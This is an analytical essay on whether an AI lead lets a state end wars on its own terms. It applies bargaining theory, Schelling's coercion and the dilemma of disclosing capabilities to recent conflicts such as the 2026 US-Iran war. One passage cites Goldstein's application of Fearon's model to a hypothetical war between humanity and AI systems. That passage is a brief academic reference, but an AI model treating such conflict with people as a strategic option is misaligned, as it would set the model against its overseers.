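# How wars and rivalries end when one side has superior AI

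## What does it take to settle a conflict, and what could an AI lead add?

War termination is the process by which fighting stops and the parties resolve the underlying dispute, freeze it or leave it to resume. Jurists and strategists have written about it since at least the sixteenth century. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a new version of the old question of whether a war or rivalry ends on the terms of the side with much better technology, and whether it stays ended.

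Winning a war is easier than settling it, if settling it means reaching an outcome that both sides keep observing because neither expects to gain by fighting again. On 23 June 2025 the United States, Israel and Iran entered a ceasefire after an air campaign that had gone badly for Iran. The American Red Cross, in *Ceasefires and IHL* (2025), noted that the parties had not released the ceasefire's details. Eight months later American planners were again picking targets in Iran. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, reports that the Pentagon's AI-assisted targeting system, Maven, helped them select more than 1,000 within 24 hours. The stronger side had gone back to war, so the June ceasefire was not a settlement.

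### How wars stop

The jurist Alberico Gentili sorted the endings of wars into three kinds: subjugation, in which the winner absorbs the loser's territory; negotiated settlement; and discontinuance of hostilities, in which the war "peters out". *From Treaties to Tweets* (Blank and Richemond-Barak, 2024), a study of how wars lost their formal endings, finds that these categories still fit. Some modern endings fall between them. All these endings can be distinguished by whose consent they need and what happens if one side is able to resume fighting.

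| Ending | Whose consent it needs | If one side could resume fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire | Both sides, often for a fixed time and area | Either may resume, subject to the terms; the armed conflict continues in law |
| Armistice | Both sides | On the older rules, either may resume after due warning if the parties set no end date |
| Negotiated peace | Both governments | Resuming means breaking a treaty and starting a new war |
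| Capitulation | The losing commander or government, on terms the winner accepts | The losers have laid down their arms and would need a new force or outside help |
| Conquest | Nobody on the losing side | No rival state remains, though its people or its allies may still fight |

The term "armistice" is ambiguous. Under the 1899 Hague *Convention (II) with Respect to the Laws and Customs of War*, an armistice only suspends military operations. A serious violation by one party entitles the other to denounce it and, in urgent cases, to attack at once. Blank and Richemond-Barak describe how states, from the armistice of the First World War onward, began to treat an armistice as a real end to the war, with no right to resume it. The American Red Cross still classes armistices as temporary halts and holds that only a peace agreement can end a conflict permanently. A government that signs an armistice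 should therefore consider the other side's incentives rather than rely on the label.

Even capitulation is an agreement, which the Hague rules oblige both parties to observe scrupulously. Conquest is therefore the only ending that doesn't require the loser's consent.

The table leaves out a winner's announcement that the war is over, because it binds nobody. In December 2018 President Trump tweeted of "historic victories" over the Islamic State group and of bringing the troops home. Four hours later the Pentagon said the campaign was not over. An American court had taken a similar view in 2015, when a Guantanamo detainee sought release because President Obama had declared the end of combat in Afghanistan. The judge held that whether a conflict continues depends on the facts on the ground and that the president's statement alone does not settle it.

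Unclear endings have become common. Blank and Richemond-Barak cite a 2010 dataset from Uppsala in which 31.9% of conflicts between 1946 and 1989 ended with neither a negotiated settlement nor a decisive victory. The share rose to 48.3% for 1990–2005, and they put it at 51% for contemporary conflicts. The data are a loose guide to how a conflict between two great powers would end, because they mix civil wars with wars between states and leave out wars that have not ended. Blank and Richemond-Barak would like wars to end more formally again, but they concede that adversaries will keep fighting for as long as peace does not look strategically better than war. That concession matters more than their case for formality, because a signed agreement does little to restrain a government that expects to do better by fighting in two years' time.

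### Force, threats and the loser's will

Conquest often fails to end a conflict, for reasons the Prussian general Clausewitz set out in *On War* early in the nineteenth century. He separated three objects of war: the enemy's armed forces, the enemy's country and the enemy's will. The attacker must destroy the forces, and must take the country because it could raise a new army. Even then the war is not over until the government and its allies sign a peace or the people submit. Fighting can break out again under full occupation, from inside the country or with help from allies. It can also resume after a peace treaty, because not every war produces a final decision and the defeated may treat the result as temporary.

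Clausewitz thought that a peace treaty ends much of the resistance that would otherwise have lingered, because every nation has many people who are inclined to peace and who then turn away from resistance. He also thought that the winner doesn't have to disarm the loser completely, which seldom happens. A state may agree to terms long before then because success seems improbable or seems to require too much sacrifice.

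The economist Thomas Schelling gave the modern version of this argument in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Its opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes taking what one wants from making someone give it. Brute force takes or destroys a thing without the enemy's consent, so it has to overcome the enemy's strength but doesn't depend on the enemy's wishes. Coercion works on those wishes through the power to hurt, and it works best when the violence is held in reserve. It requires that the victim know what the coercer wants, be able to escape the harm by complying, and lose less by complying than by suffering the harm.

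For a state with a large technological lead, the most important point is the limit on brute force. "Brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration," Schelling wrote. An army can expel, seize, disarm or kill without help from the other side. But it needs the loser's cooperation to get a treaty signed, a province run, or a weapons programme dismantled and not secretly rebuilt. Victory in battle may be only the "price of admission" to the bargaining. In 1847 the United States took Mexico City and, in Schelling's account, traded it back for everything it wanted from the war.

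The same act can be brute force at one level and coercion at another. Tactics that frighten soldiers into surrendering coerce those soldiers, but their high command has only lost troops and decides on other grounds whether to keep fighting. A swarm of AI-guided drones could clear a trench this way, and an army could win every such engagement without persuading the defenders' government to stop fighting.

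Threats also come in two kinds. Deterrence keeps an opponent from acting. Compellence, a word Schelling coined in a later chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, uses threats or limited force to make an opponent do something. The deterring side sets up its defences and waits, indefinitely if deterrence works. The compelling side must start something that it will stop only when the opponent complies, and must set a deadline that leaves enough time to comply but not so much that the opponent can ignore the demand. "Stay where you are" is also a clearer demand than "go back", which doesn't specify how far.

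Every threat needs an assurance that compliance will bring relief. A state that is deterring a rival proves this assurance every day by not shooting. A state that is compelling a rival to retreat a mile must convince it that no demand for a second mile will follow, which Schelling thought much harder to demonstrate in advance. An imposed settlement usually needs compellence to get the rival to sign and deterrence to keep it from going back on the agreement. Better AI could make both kinds of threat more frightening, but it is not obvious that it would make the assurances more believable. It may even weaken them, because a state that can easily force the first retreat could easily force another.

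### Three kinds of AI lead

An AI lead can mean having better models than a rival, making better military use of them, or getting more economic output from them. Talk of an "AI race" tends to treat the three as one, but a state can have any of them without the others.

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures for *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, and the interviewees often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, held that AI's military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process", and compared an armed force that cannot absorb the technology to a guest at a feast with a jaw wired shut. OpenAI sells AI and has an interest in customers adopting it faster, but the battlefield evidence also supports their view.

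A state can get far in the military use of AI without leading in models. Ukraine has no laboratory at the frontier of general-purpose AI, but by Späth's count more than 200 companies there are involved in making AI-powered drones. Some of these drones carry enough computing power to lock on to a moving target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. In April 2026, Ukraine's army seized a Russian position using only unmanned machines. Israel's targeting software, the Gospel, helped its forces generate around 100 targets a day in Gaza, compared with about 50 per year previously, though target counts measure activity rather than military or political results.

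Models do not automatically lead to economic output either. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million specialised AI chips, enough to generate in a single day several times as much text as all the books ever written. Yet in February 2026 they judged that this output had not changed the foundations of national power, either because the models were not capable enough or because nobody had found the right way to use them. They compare this to early electric factories, whose owners replaced the central source of mechanical power with electricity and left everything else as it was.

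Economic output and military strength reinforce each other. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that firepower between modern armies is so heavy that no system survives long, so a force built around AI would need constant replacements. A state that can produce them quickly has an advantage that better software would not provide. But its factories have to make the right equipment, and its army has to know how to use it.

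The AI gap between the United States and China is easiest for outsiders to observe in models, where it was a matter of months in late 2026. The strongest public models came from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese and some months behind. The leading labs also had stronger unreleased models, so the true gap may have been larger. The gap in models doesn't measure which country's forces use AI better or whose economy gains more from it.

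Späth takes two positions on this gap that are in tension. He writes that AI is "first-past-the-post" for Washington and Beijing, meaning that what counts is coming first. He also finds a "rubber-band" pattern, in which open models catch up with the frontier within months. If this pattern continues, the leader has only those months to turn its lead into something more durable. Späth expects the outcome to depend on whether firms can protect their best models from rivals trying to replicate them more cheaply.

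### From a lead to terms that last

For an AI lead to end a conflict on the leader's terms, four things have to follow one another:

1. A state has an AI lead of some kind.
2. The lead gives it a military or economic advantage over its rival.
3. The rival decides to yield.
4. The terms last.

Any step in this sequence can fail. Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that a lead in AI would bring a military advantage, at least between advanced militaries. Weisiger assumes the leader has artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can outperform people in every area. Clever opponents avoid being predictable, so even a perfect planner loses some of the time. An attacker takes heavy losses breaking through troops who disperse, take cover and trade ground for time, however well it has computed the route. Opponents also develop counter-measures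 to new weapons, such as the jamming systems and netting used against drones in Ukraine. The advantage would be large against an army unprepared for modern battle, and Weisiger accepts that it would grow.

The United States has done worst at getting opponents to yield once it has the advantage. Weisiger observes that a lack of military capacity was not why it failed to impose its preferred form of government on Iraq and Afghanistan. AI might even make that sort of task harder, because people who suspect that every friendly message is machine-made propaganda could resist more stubbornly. The two wars are strong evidence that battlefield superiority does not by itself produce political control. They are weaker evidence about how a rival government would respond to a limited demand, such as giving up a strip of territory or capping its missiles, because remaking a country's political system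 is about the most a victor can demand, and a whole population has to accept it. Even so, clearly weaker states often fight on over smaller stakes, which theorists explain by treating war as a form of bargaining.

Whether peace terms last also depends on the winner. The 2025 ceasefire with Iran ended when the side with the better technology chose to fight again. A loser who expects the winner to do that has less reason to yield.

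Some writers think a large enough lead would make the rival's decision irrelevant. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for a state to secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and keep that position. According to the first-mover victory argument, the first state to build sufficiently powerful AI would gain this advantage and could impose a lasting outcome on the others.

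## Why do wars continue after one side is clearly stronger?

A government that expects to lose a war can usually do better by conceding now what it would otherwise lose later, because both sides then avoid more fighting. The stronger side's large demands are therefore not enough to explain a long, lopsided war, since the weaker side could have conceded a great deal.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats the central puzzle about war as why states fight when they could negotiate. War destroys lives and resources, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of the stakes the war ends in. An explanation of war has to show what stopped them, and many familiar explanations don't. For instance, no world government exists to keep states from attacking each other, but that alone doesn't explain why two states would fight for a result they could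 have negotiated. Thirty years later, Lake and Wan (2025) titled an essay on war as a failure of bargaining *Paradigm Shift*.

### The bargaining range

In Fearon's model, two states dispute something they can divide, such as territory, with a total value of 100. If they fight, the winner takes everything. War is therefore worth 100 times its chance of winning to each state, minus its losses from the fighting.

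Suppose that the stronger side would win with probability 0.9, and that fighting costs it 5 and the weaker side 10, in the same units as the prize. Then war is worth:

- 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85 to the stronger side
- 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to the weaker side

The stronger side gains from any deal that gives it more than 85. The weaker side expects to end a war with nothing on balance, so it gains from any deal that leaves it something. Any deal that gives the stronger side between 85 and 100 is therefore better for both sides than fighting on. These deals make up the bargaining range.

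If the two armies were evenly matched and the costs stayed the same, the range would run from 45 to 60. It is 15 wide in both cases because its width is the sum of the two sides' costs, so superiority changes the terms of a deal but not whether one exists. (Near the top, the range is cut off at 100, since nobody can hand over more than everything.)

Fearon's argument rests on three assumptions, which he considered mild. There must be a true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it. The stakes must be divisible. Leaders must not prefer a 50% chance of getting everything, and otherwise nothing, to a guaranteed half. That preference would be odd in a leader who wants to stay in power, though Fearon allowed that Hitler may have had it.

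The model describes a choice made before a war, but the same arithmetic applies during one. What the two sides have already spent is gone whether they settle or not, so the 5 and the 10 then stand for the losses from fighting on from today.

### When the weaker side expects too much

If the weaker side believes that its enemy's chance of winning is 0.6 instead of 0.9, it values war at 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 and refuses anything less. The stronger side still expects 85 from fighting, so it concedes at most 15, and no deal satisfies both. The war continues until the weaker side's estimate reaches 0.75. It then demands 0.25 × 100 − 10 = 15, which is the most the stronger side will concede.

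The two sides can find a deal even if the estimate never reaches 0.9, as long as their disagreement about the odds is no larger than their combined losses from the rest of the war, here 15 points out of 100.

The stronger side would lose less by telling its opponent the truth than by fighting, but in Fearon's account the opponent can't rely on what it says, because a weaker state would say the same. Each side knows more than the other about its own forces and willingness to suffer, and can get better terms by exaggerating both. Theorists call this an information problem, meaning that the sides fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win or who would bear more, and each has reason to bluff. In Fearon's model, an announcement that a bluffer could make without loss or risk doesn't change the opponent's demand. Mobilising troops can persuade, but only because a bluffer would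 hesitate to do it, partly for fear of war.

States also hide strengths even when revealing them could help. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and knew far more about how its own untested army would fight. Russia refused to make serious concessions over Korea and Manchuria because its leaders thought Japan would have to settle for less. Fearon suggests that such disagreements persist partly because a state that reveals its war plans to the enemy loses some of the advantage they would have given it. A state would likewise lose some of its advantage by revealing a military AI system whose value depends on surprise.

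A war can also go on when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose both accept that the stronger side has a 0.9 chance of winning, but the stronger side cannot tell how much its opponent minds the fighting. The opponent may value avoiding it at 10, in which case it would just about accept losing everything, or at only 2, in which case it would insist on keeping 8. The stronger side can ask for 92, which either kind of opponent would accept, or it can ask for all 100 and, if refused, fight a war worth 85 to it. Asking for 100 yields more on average if the stronger side thinks the chance that its opponent would accept is above 7 in 15, a little under half. Fearon proved more generally that a state does best with a demand that carries some risk of war if it is unsure how much its opponent minds fighting and does not mind fighting too much itself.

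### How fighting teaches

Battles give both sides evidence that they can't get from speeches. Wagner (2000), in *Bargaining and War*, pointed out that nearly all wars end because the states agree to stop, not because one of them can no longer fight. On this view, war is part of bargaining rather than what happens after it fails. In Korea, armistice talks opened in July 1951, two years before the fighting stopped, and both armies kept fighting over hills while their delegates argued.

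In *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, Slantchev (2003) models a war in which two sides take turns proposing how to divide what they are fighting over. Each time one refuses, they fight a battle over a single objective, and a side that captures all the objectives can dictate terms. If both know how strong the other is, they settle on the first offer without fighting. If one side is unsure of the other's strength, it revises its beliefs after every battle using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

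The rule shows how the weaker side in the earlier example might get from 0.6 to 0.75. Say that it hesitates between two views of its enemy:

- The enemy is formidable, with a 0.9 chance of winning the war and a 0.8 chance of winning any one battle.
- The enemy is only its equal, with a 0.5 chance of either.

It gives the formidable view one chance in four, which averages out at 0.6 for the war. A defeat is 1.6 times as likely against a formidable enemy as against an equal one, so every defeat multiplies the odds on the formidable view by 1.6. Three defeats in a row bring the estimate for the war to about 0.73. The fourth brings it to 0.77, and a deal becomes possible. But if the weaker side wins a single battle along the way, it has to lose six before it reaches the same point. (This leaves out the ground that changes hands in each battle, which alters the odds as well as the beliefs.)

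The two sides learn slowly from battles which of them is stronger, and a lucky day for the losing side can prolong a war that it will still lose. Slantchev thought that Wagner had put too much weight on the battlefield, where participants often disagree about what happened. Behaviour in negotiations can reveal more. A side that rejects a decent offer has to fight another battle, and a weak side cannot fight many, so a refusal is some evidence of strength. A very strong side may make an absurd demand, knowing that the enemy will reject it, to show that it can bear the delay.

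Slantchev called the result the principle of convergence. Once the two sides' expectations are close enough, fighting no longer gives them useful information, and they can settle without agreeing on who would win. In the worked example, the weaker side signs a settlement while still giving itself a one-in-four chance of winning, which its enemy thinks is far too high.

A weak state also benefits when its stronger opponent isn't sure how weak it is. The stronger side will offer more than it needs to, so the weak state may gain by fighting a little and then settling, even if it would certainly lose a fight to the finish. Slantchev concluded that a state can rationally start a war it expects to lose.

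The proof behind these results contained an error. In a correction published under the same title, Slantchev (2006) reported that the sequence in which weak, middling and strong opponents reveal themselves one after another is harder to obtain than the original article had claimed. If the parties are patient, a middling opponent will often join the strong one in making demands that are sure to be rejected, and wait for a better offer. Slantchev held that the article's conclusions about war survive, and in the corrected version beliefs still converge and patience still prolongs the fight. If anything, the correction gives negotiators less reason to take a hard line at face value.

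### What learning cannot explain

If wars end once the sides have learned enough about each other's strength, most should be short, and most wars between states have been. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) cites figures for 78 of them between 1816 and 1985. They lasted about fifteen months on average, and only 13 lasted three years or more, though those 13 were among the most destructive. Civil wars run much longer. Of 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Fighters who have faced each other for a decade are unlikely to still be learning how strong the other side is. Powell quotes Fearon's later judgement that they generally know this after a few years of an insurgency.

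Powell also complains that models of learning give a strange account of the 1930s. In these models, a state with full information would always rather appease a dissatisfied rival than fight it, however much it had to concede, because a deal avoids the losses of war. War happens only when a state offers too little by mistake. Britain made growing concessions to Germany while it was unsure what Hitler wanted. But what it learned about his aims made war more likely, and it went to war after it had become more certain of them. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really meant to annex land in the East, he could see no way of "accommodating him".

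Britain lacked a deal that it could expect Germany to keep. This is a commitment problem, in which the sides fail to reach a deal because at least one of them would later gain by breaking it. Both sides may know the odds perfectly and agree that giving the stronger side 90 percent of what they are fighting over is better for each of them than war. The weaker side will still refuse if it expects the stronger side to come back for the remaining 10 percent. In Powell's analysis, such failures usually involve large, rapid shifts in power.

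In *How Wars End* (2009), Dan Reiter argues that a side that expects its enemy to break any settlement may hold out for total victory, even while losing battles, because total victory would leave the enemy unable to break the peace. One of his cases is Britain's refusal to negotiate in 1940, after the fall of France. If Britain's demands had depended only on what the fighting showed about relative strength, it should have lowered them after such terrible news from the battlefield.

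The two problems can also make each other worse. Fearon's *Fighting rather than bargaining* considers sides that cannot commit to their own offers once they see that the other is willing to accept. Accepting is then dangerous. In the worked example, a weaker side that accepts 15 reveals that it doesn't want to go on fighting, and its enemy may withdraw the 15 and offer 5. Both sides may then fight for a long time without making a serious offer, although each would like to stop. Some wars have long periods without serious offers, and this explanation fits them better than one in which the sides steadily exchange improving proposals.

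Commentators on the American and Israeli war with Iran, which began in February 2026, have divided along these lines. *Fighting While Talking* (Curlee and Tabatabai 2026), by two former US national security officials, reads that summer's exchange of strikes and offers as the sides finding out how much each would sacrifice. *Why the US-Iran War Has No Endgame* (2026), an unsigned analysis in the Cypriot outlet Politis, argues in effect that the military balance had been clear for months. On its account, neither government trusted the other to honour an agreement, and Iran's negotiators could point to strikes carried out while talks were still scheduled. The distrust is well documented. But a clear military balance doesn't remove the information problem, because the two governments could agree about who had the better forces and still misjudge who would tire first. In August 2026 Tehran was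 betting that President Trump would tire before Iran did.

Some disputes, such as those over a throne or a holy place, seem to allow no compromise. If the prize cannot be divided, the only possible outcome in the range from 85 to 100 is the one in which the weaker side gets nothing. Fearon doubted that many stakes are indivisible by nature, since states can pay each other, trade one issue against another, take turns or draw lots. A lottery that gave the stronger side the prize nine times out of ten would be worth 90 to it and 10 to its rival, and both would prefer that to war. Powell argues that indivisible stakes are another commitment problem, because such a deal exists but is hard to keep. If the stronger side lost the draw, it would have nothing and could expect 85 from attacking.

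### The balance of power in the data

Bennett and Stam (1996), in *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985*, estimated what makes wars long or short. Military capabilities, strategy and terrain together mattered more than the states' type of government. Mobilisation and strategic surprise made little difference on average. The article misreported how accurately its model predicted the length of wars, but a later re-examination, *Revisiting predictions of war duration*, corrected the figures and found that the model still predicted significantly better than a naive forecast.

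Slantchev's *How initiators end their wars* (2004) tested the theory of learning on 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, and the results supported its main predictions. What states learned during a war outweighed what they could have known before it. States that started wars tended to do worse the longer the war lasted, and greater uncertainty was associated with longer wars. Stronger initiators were also slower to revise their estimates. A state with a technological lead may therefore be slow to notice that its victory is taking longer than planned, which would add to the difficulty caused by the weaker side's slow learning.

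These studies treat a whole war as one case. Ramsay (2008), in *Settling It on the Field*, looked inside wars, at 379 battles between 35 pairs of enemies from 1904 to 1982, and asked after each battle whether the war between that pair had ended. On average it had about one time in eleven. Ramsay tested several expectations:

| Expectation | What Ramsay found |
|---|---|
| Lopsided wars end sooner | The balance of capabilities matters, but not in a straight line: the chance of an ending has a distinct spike over part of the range |
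| A war is likelier to end when one side is losing troops at a much higher rate | No clear effect (an estimate of 0.09, with a standard error of 0.07) |
| A shocking victory ends wars | No statistically significant effect |
| The run of victories matters | Each net victory for the side that started the war lowers the chance of an ending by about one percentage point |

Ramsay interprets the last row to mean that an attacker who keeps winning becomes more confident of winning a war to the finish, and so fights on. An attacker who keeps losing becomes more willing to negotiate. If that is right, repeated victories produced by better technology could lengthen a war by raising the winner's demands faster than the loser lowers its own.

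I would be a mistake to lean hard on that coefficient, though.

The effect disappears if Ramsay's model leaves out the number of days of battle, and the model accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The data come from a US Army collection that excludes naval battles and mostly covers wars involving Western powers and Israel.

Taken together, the studies suggest that the balance of power is one influence on how long a war lasts, but not a dominant one. They give little support for predicting a war's length from prewar comparisons of forces, which would include comparisons of AI capabilities.

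### Misjudgement, motive and luck

Critics object that real leaders do not reason like this. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, whose work Fearon discusses, attributed the optimism that precedes wars to national moods with no basis in fact. Fearon accepts that leaders have biases and that analysts with identical information can disagree because war is complicated. He claims only that even leaders without these failings could end up fighting. In a war already under way, no deal exists until the mistaken estimate of 0.6 rises to 0.75, whatever caused the mistake. But the cause greatly affects how long that takes, since four defeats in a row will not persuade a leader whose generals report them as victories.

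Another objection is that people fight for honour, faith or independence, none of which fits easily on a scale from 0 to 100. But the cost terms already reflect how much each side cares about the stakes. A country that cares intensely has a low cost relative to the prize, even if the destruction is terrible. Curlee and Tabatabai, for example, say the war was about survival for Iran's rulers but was a war of choice for Washington. If caring more lowers the weaker side's cost in the example from 10 to 2, the range shrinks to between 85 and 92 but doesn't vanish. It would vanish only if the weaker side valued the fighting itself at more than 5, which is its enemy's cost.

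That reply is logically sound, but nobody can observe a nation's cost of war relative to the stakes, so a theorist can always choose a number afterwards that fits what happened. Gartzke made a related point in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, since states often face uncertainty and still settle. Whether a particular dispute ends in war is then partly chance, so these conditions can't fully explain a single case. The model is better at identifying what makes wars longer or more likely than at predicting a particular war.

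### If AI makes the war cheaper for the stronger side

Suppose that AI lets the stronger side fight with fewer casualties and at less expense, so that its cost falls from 5 to 1 while everything else stays the same. War is now worth 89 to it, and its minimum demand rises from 85 to 89. A range still exists, from 89 to 100, but the deals most generous to the weaker side have gone. If the weaker side still believes in its 0.6, the war also becomes harder to end:

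| Case | Stronger side concedes at most | Weaker side demands at least | War goes on until the belief reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs of 5 and 10 | 15 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Stronger side's cost falls to 1 | 11 | 30 | 0.79 |
| Weaker side's cost rises to 20 | 15 | 20 | 0.65 |
| Both changes | 11 | 20 | 0.69 |

The effect of AI therefore depends on whose costs it changes. Weapons that spare the attacker's soldiers reduce how much the two sides can disagree and still reach a deal, while weapons that do more harm to the defender increase it. The second effect is larger in this example only because the assumed change in costs is larger.

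Lower fighting costs also encourage the stronger side to gamble, because the further war that follows a refusal is less unpleasant. In the earlier case where it did not know its opponent's costs, it asked for everything only if it thought the chance of a soft opponent was nearly half or more. With a cost of 1, a little over a quarter is enough.

Taken to the extreme, this leaves nothing to bargain over, because a side that was certain to win at no cost would accept nothing short of 100. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a possible conflict between people and AI systems. It notes that the costs of conflict fall as the gap in power approaches its limit, and that models of strategy don't apply to a person stepping on an anthill.

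No recent war has come close to that. Maven sped up the choice of Iranian targets, but the strikes still consumed missiles, and Iran's pressure on shipping still drove up the price of oil. By August, according to Politis, the United States' strategic oil reserve had fallen to its lowest level since 1983, and some stocks of long-range munitions and allied interceptors had shrunk by more than three-quarters. Choosing targets faster may deplete those stocks sooner.

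## Does an AI lead make the likely winner easier to see?

In the worked example, the war goes on until the weaker side raises its estimate of the enemy's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.75. Lost battles raise that estimate slowly. AI might raise it faster, or even before any fighting, if both governments had better forecasts or if the side ahead in AI could show what its systems can do.

### Better forecasts

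Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI systems had become about as accurate as experts at predicting world events within the past year. They suggest that, in an extreme case, AI could work out roughly what ministers had said in private without a spy or a leak.

With such intelligence, the leading side would no longer have to gamble on how much its opponent minds fighting. But this would not correct the weaker side's overestimate of its own chances. The weaker side would need better forecasts of its own, which are hard to make with poorer AI and little access to the leading side's secrets.

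Pruet and colleagues warn that better information can also tempt a state to attack by making it confident that it can win. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* lists wars that states started in the expectation of a quick victory, often because of new technology. Germany trusted its railways and heavy industry in 1914, and the United States trusted precision strikes in Iraq in 2003. The list is one-sided because most of its wars went badly, and Brookings accepts that quick victories do happen. Still, the list is a reason to doubt that a government with a new technology will judge its odds well.

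### What outsiders can count

Two rivals can each count the other's tanks and get similar numbers, which help them predict, though imperfectly, who would win a war. They have no equivalent measure for AI. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Chhabra of Anthropic estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by six to nine months, and that the lead would be around 18 months if Chinese developers could not train their models on the outputs of American ones. Even if Beijing accepted those figures, nobody knows how to convert a nine-month lead into a probability of winning a war.

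Pruet and colleagues note that models tend to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time, so a high test score in one suggests general ability. But with more computing power, a model can do many tasks that it fails when it reasons briefly, so a state's capabilities depend on how much computing power it can use as well as on the models it has built.

Small differences in ability may also have large effects. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a military trap, where a move seems attractive unless the planner looks far enough ahead. If one side's systems can plan just far enough ahead to spot such traps and the other's cannot, the first side can set traps that the second will not see, but a slightly smaller gap might give it no advantage.

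Pruet and colleagues propose two national measures that would be closer to counting tanks: the rate at which a country can produce model output of a given quality, and how long it would take to bring that capacity online after deciding to use computing for national purposes. Both would be useful, but they measure resources, much as steel production did in earlier wars. Pruet and colleagues also point out that a rival may be essentially unable to detect a discovery made in a small data centre.

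According to Goldstein, people and AI systems might disagree about who would win a war between them, partly because AI is hard to measure. This applies less to two states, which can also study each other's troops, factories and past campaigns.

Observers can misjudge even equipment in plain view. Holmes (2020) recalls in *Article Review 145*, a review of work on military secrecy, that Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck and looked invincible. American ships looked unimpressive because they kept their missiles in silos inside the hull, but they were far better.

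### The disclosure dilemma

A leader that thinks its rival underrates it could simply show what it has. For some capabilities this is self-defeating, as Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, explain. The argument goes as follows:

1. The weaker side makes concessions only if it believes that the leader would probably win.
2. It will not believe a claim that a bluffer could make just as easily, so the leader has to offer proof.
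3. For some capabilities, the proof helps the rival find a countermeasure.
4. Once the rival has the countermeasure, the capability no longer helps the leader win, and the rival has less reason to concede.

The leader can therefore keep such a capability for war or use it in bargaining, but has trouble doing both. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring then revealed the secret, and the United States took years to recover even part of the capability. The United States faces the same problem with its reported cyber and electronic methods of disabling North Korean missiles before launch. If North Korea understood which flaws these methods exploit, it could fix them.

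The third premise is the most open to challenge. A new tank still works after the enemy has seen it. Green and Long advise governments to ask, before revealing a capability, whether they could replace it and how easily the rival could counter it. In 1983 the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The interception capability was not unique, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul. Green and Long's later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, finds that states in long peacetime rivalries are more likely to reveal a capability when they can replace it and the rival would find it hard to counter.

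A state can also show what a technology does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it wanted Moscow to know the technology was real but fed Soviet intelligence false details about it. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, describes revealing a capability so that rivals will spend money defending against something they only partly understand. But a rival that suspects either tactic will discount later disclosures.

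Military AI capabilities differ in how useful they remain once revealed. An enemy can watch a large drone force at work and still have trouble stopping it. A method of breaking into a particular radar network works only until someone repairs the flaw. An AI system that keeps finding new flaws is somewhere in between, because its owner can reveal one flaw and look for another.

### A demonstration and a secret compared

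Suppose the weaker side thinks there is a one in four chance that the leader has an AI system that can shut down the weaker side's air-defence radars. The leader would win the war with probability 0.9 if it has the system and 0.5 if it doesn't. The weaker side therefore puts the leader's overall chance of winning at 0.6.

The weaker side will reach an estimate of 0.75 only if it comes to think that the system is 62.5% likely to exist. For that, it needs evidence that is five times as likely to come from a leader that has the system as from one that is bluffing. The table gives four separate cases, with chances assumed for illustration. In the last case, half of the leaders that had the system would have demonstrated it.

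| What the leader does | Chance of this if the system is real | Chance of this if it is not | Weaker side's new estimate | Least it will accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announces the system | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 30 |
| Publishes record test scores | 1 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 24 |
| Shuts down a radar for ten minutes | 1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 9 |
| Stays silent | 0.5 | 1 | 0.56 | 34 |

A leader that really has the system concedes at most 15, so only the radar demonstration makes a deal possible. Any government can make an announcement, and a government with excellent models can publish test scores even if its army cannot use them. Shutting down a radar is harder to fake, though a bluffer might manage it once, for instance by bribing an operator. Shutting down several stations on the same night would be more convincing.

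Even a real demonstration doesn't prove that the leader is strong in other respects. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu list three situations in which a state might reveal a secret capability, and one is when it is weak on the battlefield.

The table does not account for the weaker side's engineers repairing the radars after the demonstration. Suppose the demonstration is completely convincing, but the repairs cut the leader's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.7. The weaker side would then insist on 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20, so the leader could get at most 80 by agreement. The leader could expect 85 by attacking without a demonstration, so it attacks. Both sides would have avoided this war if the leader could have proved its strength without weakening itself.

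In this example, the leader does better by keeping its secrets if demonstrating them would lower its chance of winning by more than 15 points. That threshold is the sum of the two sides' losses from fighting, which is also the most that a deal could save. If AI cuts the leader's own losses from 5 to 1, the threshold falls to 11. A state that loses less by fighting therefore has more reason to keep its secrets.

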